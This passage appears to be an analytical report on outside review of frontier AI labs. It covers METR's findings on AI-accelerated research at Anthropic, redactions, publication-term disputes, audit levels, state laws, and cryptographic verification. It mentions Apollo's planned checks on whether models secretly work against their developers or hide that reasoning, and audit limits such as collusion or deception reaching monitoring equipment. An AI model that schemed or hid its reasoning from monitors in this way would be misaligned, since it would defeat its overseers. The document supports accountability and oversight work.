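The result depends on how METR analysed the data, and other choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. It said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or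 3. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work is uncertain.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though it thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. If these estimates are right, AI alone may not have doubled Anthropic's pace. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. If the pace had instead tripled, it would have been 1.4 without AI, and AI would have multiplied it by about 2.1. METR's range includes both cases.

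METR had access to internal models, and adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. People who could see only those models would have underestimated how fast the company was progressing.

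### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information in the assessment. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to keep out confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This could be a safety reason or a commercial one. Brinsa (2026) recalls in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Someone who believes that should not want to show other developers how to speed up. But a company that cared only about keeping its lead would remove the same passages and could truthfully give the same explanation.

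Under its agreement, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, which was not always possible with the report on four companies.

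They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. According to Brinsa, most but apparently not all of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had about doubled. Another qualified team might have interpreted the same data differently, as members of the American biosecurity board did with one of the H5N1 papers. No other team has published its own interpretation of the Anthropic data.

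Readers are least able to check the assessment's conclusion about future progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This is one of the most alarming conclusions in the assessment, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers who doubt the conclusion about past progress can at least look at the index and try another way of fitting the trend.

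There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It published harsh criticism of Anthropic in May and October, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But METR exists to study this kind of danger, so sceptics may think it was inclined to find it. Access to more of the evidence would help to settle the matter. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators examine what the public cannot.

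### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare them. Brinsa compares their claims about research speed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

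METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and it matched Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high. But a reader could just as easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, so 1.3 would leave plenty of room, while 1.97 means the company may already have crossed it. The public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure Anthropic was of the estimate.

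Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from METR's review but apparently chose not to, and it deserves credit for letting readers see that wording. The episode is good evidence for giving reviewers a company's complete argument, because no outsider with only the public report could have noticed the gap.

The wording also matters in practice because crossing that threshold can trigger an external review. METR said only that the July models had plausibly crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", judging by METR's findings and the wording of the policy. She did not present this as METR's official view.

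### The argument over publication terms

While METR was working at Anthropic, companies and evaluators were negotiating what future reviewers could publish. Amodei said in September that external evaluators should have the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also said they would welcome embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

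On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published a letter calling for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's own risk assessors. Under its conditions, evaluators should also be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and each company should bring in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

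The forum's members include METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2. Some of the groups behind the letter therefore stood to receive the access they were demanding, but they also had the most experience of working without it.

Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. These terms were tighter than their leaders' statements suggested. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what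 a company considers valuable intellectual property.

The worry about leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator like METR that works with several frontier companies is an attractive target. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believed that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

The proposed precautions also have drawbacks. An employee may be less willing to describe a problem if a colleague is there to monitor the evaluator. Barring individuals from working at two companies at once would still let an organisation send a separate team to each, but barring whole organisations from doing so would have made METR's report on four companies impossible.

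Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it already knew made their own decisions about methods, findings and publication, while it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms that were still learning how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

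Anthropic's reply seems inconsistent with the METR review that appeared a week later. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, even though METR had worked with it for at least a year. Anthropic didn't use the veto, so it may have been describing what it did in practice. But without a contract that protects publication, an evaluator has to depend on the company's restraint.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. The main change was employee-level access to Anthropic's systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限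 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the six could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

These terms nearly meet the letter's demand for equal access but only partly meet its demand for freedom to publish. Anthropic has no veto, so it can't hide that METR has reached an unwelcome conclusion. But the November assessment shows how much a company with a right to redact can remove while leaving the conclusion in place.

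Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. An embedded evaluator can do little to provide such tests if only people inside the company can repeat them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that develops tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). In the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI said that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include source code, training data, technical documents, conversations with staff,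 and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he did not think the agreements fulfilled Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Assessors who receive selected material can investigate only what it covers, so they cannot come across other problems by chance, as an employee can. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises AI companies had made to the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the agreements were a pilot that would lead to fuller access. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that others criticised the restrictions on access.

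METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, using checkpoints and records that OpenAI provides, but it needs OpenAI's agreement to follow a worrying lead into another model's training. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

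Goodfire's work is further from an outside review. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and find faults. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public a less direct check on what OpenAI says about them. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

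Apollo disclosed more detailed publication rules. It planned to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward models for doing so.
- Thorough testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

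Apollo will publish two reports, one on incentives in training and one on testing, internal use and detection. In each, it will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. Stating the four claims in advance lets readers check whether the final reports address them all.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. This rule works less well when the same passage is both embarrassing and confidential. For example, if Apollo found that a training method had encouraged deception, a description of the method would be the most important evidence against OpenAI and could also help its rivals. Apollo could report the conclusion,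 but readers might never see the evidence.

Apollo's rules are stricter about what employees say in conversation. Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that managers shortened a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this if the test records establish it. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI might have a good reason to refuse, since the employee could be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the employee said.

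## What would make outside review independent of the company?

METR and Apollo got better terms in late 2026 than earlier reviewers had, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to them. Either company could ask for more restrictive terms next time. A reviewer is independent only if the company can't reward or punish it for its findings.

The table lists seven things a company usually controls. Most of the remedies come from *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors.

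| What the company controls | How it could use this | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hire a reviewer whose methods rarely find trouble | Accredited auditors on standard terms, or a regulator that assigns them | So few people have the skills that an assigned auditor may lack them |
| Payment | Become a client the reviewer can't afford to lose | A cap on income from one client, or payment through insurers, a levy or a public fund | There are few frontier companies to share the bill, and little evidence about which scheme works |
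| Scope | Offer its best-behaved product for inspection | An audit of the whole company, with freedom to follow leads | More staff time and more exposed secrets |
| Time | Hand over material days before a release | Enough time for each test, and findings that lapse after a major change | Slower releases, and disputes over which changes are major |
| Access | Leave out awkward records | Work inside the company, random checks of its logs, and an adverse finding if it refuses without good reason | More people who could leak something |
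| Publication | Cut the report or stop it | A contract without a veto right, and an arbitrator for disputed cuts | Delay, and one more person who reads the secrets |
| Renewal | Drop a critic the following year | Appointments that last several years | A reviewer who stays for years may grow too friendly, and a weak one is hard to replace |

### What dependence did to research elsewhere

Banning fees that depend on the result is an obvious safeguard, but funding can affect findings even when nobody pays for a particular result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

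These are correlations, and the companies may have paid people who already held convenient views. Funding such people would mislead the public just as much. Drug companies funded only heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of these researchers became prominent.

Companies can also fund good research that draws attention away from the harms of their own products. Coca-Cola financed studies of how inactivity causes obesity, and tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Both subjects are real and important. An AI company could similarly commission excellent audits of whether its model helps terrorists but none of whether it misleads customers.

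A current project has a similar gap. Meta will give four outside laboratories data about its teenage users, but the laboratories are not allowed to ask what posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories can't check that result or look for similar ones.

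Several kinds of control combined in Meta's study of the 2020 American election. The two academics who led the outside team had existing ties to Meta, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. Meta had to approve every experiment. The observer who oversaw the process called it "independence by permission".

The team registered its plans in advance, which normally reassures readers that nobody changed the analysis to get a better result. But registration didn't prevent Meta from changing its platform. During the study, the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the journal's reviewers didn't know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory's chimneys only while somebody measures its pollution. An AI company could similarly tighten a model's safeguards only during an audit, so auditors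 need to check that they are testing the system that customers use.

Giving auditors access to every document won't help if the company avoided creating the important ones. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. In such cases, auditors would need the right to run new tests.

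### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a rigorous check in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. Its four levels of assurance differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
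|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Undisclosed systems, abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Several months; some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
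| 3 (high) | Several years; weights, training data, any system or decision | The company has made no large secret training run | Collusion, or deception that reaches the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | The company is keeping an agreement even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

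The levels measure how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor at level 3 could report with great confidence that the safeguards are poor. At levels 1 and 2, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but has to assume the company isn't lying.

Brundage and the other contributors recommend level 1 for every frontier company and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. METR came closer to level 2 during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, because it interviewed staff and saw a great deal of internal data, but it still relied on the company's figures for much that it couldn't measure. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January. The proposal's most optimistic dates for reaching them were early and late 2027, if someone soon began funding the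 research.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still miss dangers. A company might protect its public model well while its staff use a stronger one with fewer restrictions. It might switch on a new tool the day after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a well-defended website doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights from a badly guarded data centre.

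Outside review was still far from this in December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. They worked under confidential contracts that each company negotiated separately, and some system cards didn't name them. They usually tested a model once, although companies kept changing it afterwards. The proposal's contributors knew of no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture, and of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Since then, one reviewer, METR, has gone well beyond this usual practice in its work inside one company, Anthropic.

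### Rules for auditors

Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not own shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they held. Auditing firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company. These rules are hard to apply because many experts in the field have worked for frontier companies and still hold their shares. As a compromise, the proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical work under somebody else's direction.

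Somebody also has to check disclosures. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people whom the company has funded, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. One person may publish several papers or none, so these figures don't give the share of undisclosed funding. But the researchers also found academics who had worked with a company or taken its money without declaring it as a competing interest. They suggest that journals share a database of competing interests, with retraction as a possible penalty for hiding them.

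Payment is the hardest problem. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor that charged every client the same would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and ten to meet a 10% limit. There are barely that many frontier companies, so the auditor would have to audit nearly all of them, take on smaller AI companies as well, or work under a looser limit.

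If insurers paid for the review, it would avoid this problem, and insurers want an accurate estimate of the risk because they lose money when it is wrong. But an insurer has no financial reason to consider losses beyond the largest claim it would have to pay, and a catastrophe would cost far more than that. An industry levy wouldn't have this weakness, though somebody would still have to decide who got the money. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't choose between these schemes, but it says that at level 3 the money must come from somewhere other than the company under audit.

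It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal. This body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. Several governments would appoint its board so that no single government could control it.

To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, with different people reading different material. They would be liable for leaks. The company's board and senior executives would get the full report, and in some cases so would a regulator. The public would get a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about whether to leave something out of the summary, an arbitrator would decide.

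The proposal's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organizations would gain work if audits were required, though the rules would also restrict them.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI safety, doesn't require developers to involve outside evaluators. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the law's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1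 billion of damage, in a single incident.

A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each cut as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to show that text to anyone.

The release report is due only when a company makes a model available to others, so the public gets no such report for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company keeps for itself. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and Californians can't obtain it under the public-records law.

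New York nearly went further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit and a requirement that companies make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

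The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its redaction rule is almost word for word the same as California's. However, it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that may consider further reporting or publication duties, including having companies send it their frameworks. The large developers share the office's costs but don't choose its staff, and a levy of this kind could also pay for auditors.

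Illinois restored the audit, becoming the first state to require one every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and some other duties begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor could read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, though the company could insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The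 attorney general and the state's emergency agency would also get the redacted copy.

The audit in that bill covers compliance, meaning whether the company published what it had to and followed its own framework. A company could pass by setting a very high threshold for danger and staying below it. The penalties are also small for businesses of this size. Latham & Watkins give a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a first fine might cost no more than a level 2 audit. However, a compliance audit may cost less than a level 2 audit, and a violation could also hurt the company's reputation.

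The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many developers had signed by late 2025, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Signatories must get independent evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. They also send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, redacting only what national security law requires.

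| Rule | What the public gets | Permitted reasons for cuts | Who else sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summaries at release | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody automatically |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | The same | Nobody automatically |
| Illinois SB 315, engrossed bill | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report | The same | The auditor |
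| EU code of practice | Summaries, where they help people assess or reduce the risk | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office |

The three American laws require a record of the company's redactions but let the company decide what to redact. The record is still useful because a false justification could bring a penalty, and an investigator could later ask for the full text. In Illinois an outsider would also know what the company had cut, including from the auditor's own report, but the bill doesn't let the auditor overrule a cut. Only the European code takes the decision away from the company, and only for what the regulator sees. New York's earlier version would have done the same for what two state bodies see. None of these rules lets anyone but the company decide what the public may read, a decision the arbitrator in *Frontier AI Auditing* would make.

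The White House Accord of September 2026 is legally weaker because its commitments are voluntary. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be hired before the standards are set. The hiring deadline also doesn't settle what the auditors may see or publish. If the contracts let a company veto publication, the public could learn only that an audit took place.

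### Would compulsory review work?

Companies worry that compulsory disclosure would leak hazards or trade secrets. The state laws mostly avoid this by letting companies redact both. The risk is greater with auditors, who see the full text and may work for several rivals. But a frontier company already trusts many people with its secrets. At least 200 Anthropic employees must see its complete risk report, so a team of six auditors would add at most 3% to the number of readers. Auditors who work for several companies are still attractive targets, so they need separate teams and monitored computers. Prospective buyers of a company already read its confidential papers under these conditions.

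The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people do this work full time. If there are 300, and a level 2 audit takes ten of them six months, they could complete 60 audits a year, which is plenty. But if a level 3 audit takes 40 people a full year, they could cover only seven companies. A law that required level 3 now would probably lead to rushed audits labeled as level 3. Illinois has allowed time for more people to train, and the proposal suggests recruiting academics and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills.

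Adding auditors would not necessarily make review more independent. Enron's and Wirecard's auditors were large professional firms, and the proposal acknowledges that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest after decades of reform. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer do too much of its own certification. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0. They may have backed it because they thought it sensible, or because they would choose the auditors and edit the reports. They seem less likely to have wanted to burden small rivals, because a startup with revenue below $500 million wouldn't need an audit.

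Government review can also be secret. In California and New York, reports of serious incidents and of the risks from internal use are exempt from public-records laws. The agencies will publish yearly summaries of the incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form. Because there are so few large developers, an agency may have to leave out a lot to keep readers from recognising a company. There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, since companies may be more candid with an agency that can't be made to publish what they tell it. An agency can also investigate a company without telling the public everything it knows, but citizens then have to trust the agency as well as the company.

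*Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution controls the oversight of AI. If a private auditor and a regulator both read the full text, the public might hear about it when they disagreed. A regulator could also publish its opinion of the redactions without revealing the redacted text. For example, it could say that it had read 12 redacted passages in a company's risk report and thought 9 needed to stay secret. Neither California nor New York requires its agency to publish such an opinion.

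## Can a claim be checked without publishing the hazardous detail?

When a regulator or an auditor reads the secret evidence and publishes an opinion, the public still has to trust them. Cryptography and computer-checked mathematics can sometimes remove the need for trust by letting anyone run the check while the company keeps the dangerous part secret. Technology companies used four methods of this kind in 2026.

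| Method | What the company supplies | What anyone can verify | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A fingerprint of a secret document now, and the document later | The document existed on that date and nobody has changed it | Whether the finding is typical and, until the company reveals it, whether it is real |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that its secret passes a public test | The company has a secret that passes | Whether the test is the right one and has no bugs |
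| Provable inference | A fingerprint of a model's weights, and a proof for a reply | The model with that fingerprint produced the reply | Whether the reply is true or the model is safe |
| Checkable product | Something the model made, such as a mathematical proof | The product is correct | How often the model fails and how much people helped |

### Sealing a finding and opening it later

A commitment lets a company fix a secret finding now and reveal it later. The company combines the finding, m, with a long random number, r, and puts them through a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. It then publishes the result, c = H(m, r). Once the danger has passed, the company publishes m and r, and anyone can check whether H(m, r) equals c. Nobody can work out the finding from c, and the company can't find a different document that gives the same c.

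The random number r matters when the secret is easy to guess. Suppose a company commits to its estimate of how much AI has sped up its research, and everyone expects a figure between 1.00 and 3.00. There are only 201 possible answers to two decimal places, so without r an outsider could hash them all in a moment and see which one matches. If r is 128 bits long, the outsider would also have to try more than 10³⁸ random numbers for each answer.

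Anthropic used commitments for some of the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and working exploits. The documents included two attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and three weaknesses in cryptography libraries. The researchers describe hashing each document as it stood and don't mention adding a random number. If they didn't add one, it probably did no harm, since nobody is likely to guess every character of a technical report.

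They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people who had to fix it. Because that period starts with the report, a flaw that waited months for human review before being reported could stay secret for much longer than 135 days after its hash was published.

In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the sealed files "could be empty". Once a file is open, anyone can run the exploit against the old software and confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but not that the model found it without help. The 15 documents also can't settle the disputed claim about thousands of serious flaws, because Anthropic chose which 15 to mention.

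A larger commitment could have helped with that. Suppose Anthropic had published a hash of every report, then later released 100 reports picked by a public lottery. If 90 of them were real, readers could have concluded that about 83% to 94% of all the reports were real. Hashing thousands of files takes very little computation, but the company would have had to wait for maintainers to fix the flaws in the sample before releasing it.

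A company can also misuse commitments by sealing ten contradictory forecasts and opening only the one that came true. Anthropic made this harder for itself by listing all its hashes in one place and promising to open every one, so readers can see which are still sealed.

### Proving something about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim without ever revealing the secret behind it. Suppose Ann has a red pen and a green pen that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben puts the pens behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the colours differ, Ann can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right all 20 times is less than one in a million. Ben is therefore convinced that the pens differ,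 but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Ann's method has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: someone with a true claim can convince the checker.
- Soundness: someone with a false claim will almost certainly fail.
- Zero knowledge: the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.

*How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* explains that in most practical proof systems, the prover first commits to the secret, and the checker then sends random challenges. A company acting as the prover can't answer challenges from the whole public, so its software hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. Anyone can later check the finished proof without contacting the company.

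Google published such a proof in spring 2026 for the quantum computing result whose method it kept secret. It said it had designed quantum circuits that could break a 256-bit key in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much else. According to Google, one version needed at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations. Another needed up to 1,450 qubits but only 70 million of those operations.

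Publishing the circuits would have given future attackers a blueprint. Announcing the figures without support would also have been risky. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* points out that an unsubstantiated estimate can itself damage confidence in a currency. The zero-knowledge proof let outsiders check the figures without seeing the circuits. SecurityWeek describes the approach as a proposed model for similar disclosures and reports that Google developed it in coordination with the US government.

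Experts received the withholding fairly well. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography company, called it a reasonable use of the technique for a problem with "no good precedent", but also discussed what the proof left out. For example, the proof can't establish how long an attack would take. Google concluded that early quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes, but that estimate also depends on how fast and reliable those machines turn out to be, and the proof covers only the circuit.

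*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a proof that beat Google's on every measure, two weeks after Google's appeared. The company did this by exploiting several bugs in the code Google used to produce its proof, not by advancing quantum computing. Google fixed the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims.

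Bugs like these are a general weakness of the method. OtterSec (2026), another security company, used mistakes in other proof systems to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample, which is impossible. Trail of Bits could find Google's bugs because it could examine the code. If a company kept both its finding and its checking code secret, the public would still have to trust the company, because outsiders couldn't examine the code for bugs.

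An AI company could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a file that crashes a particular version of a browser. But it would have to name the browser, which tells attackers where to look. The proof would also show only that the browser crashes, not whether an attacker could exploit the crash. Carlini and colleagues, for example, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

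### Proving which model answered

Someone who pays to use a closed model can't be sure which model is answering. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the reply. The post introduces FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

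FlashProve combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights once. It can then produce a proof that a model with those weights gave a particular reply to a particular request. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the request and the reply, and learns nothing about the weights.

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes and that it covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds.

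Producing proofs takes the most computation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, it took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. This is still rapid progress. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, and in February *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best existing methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

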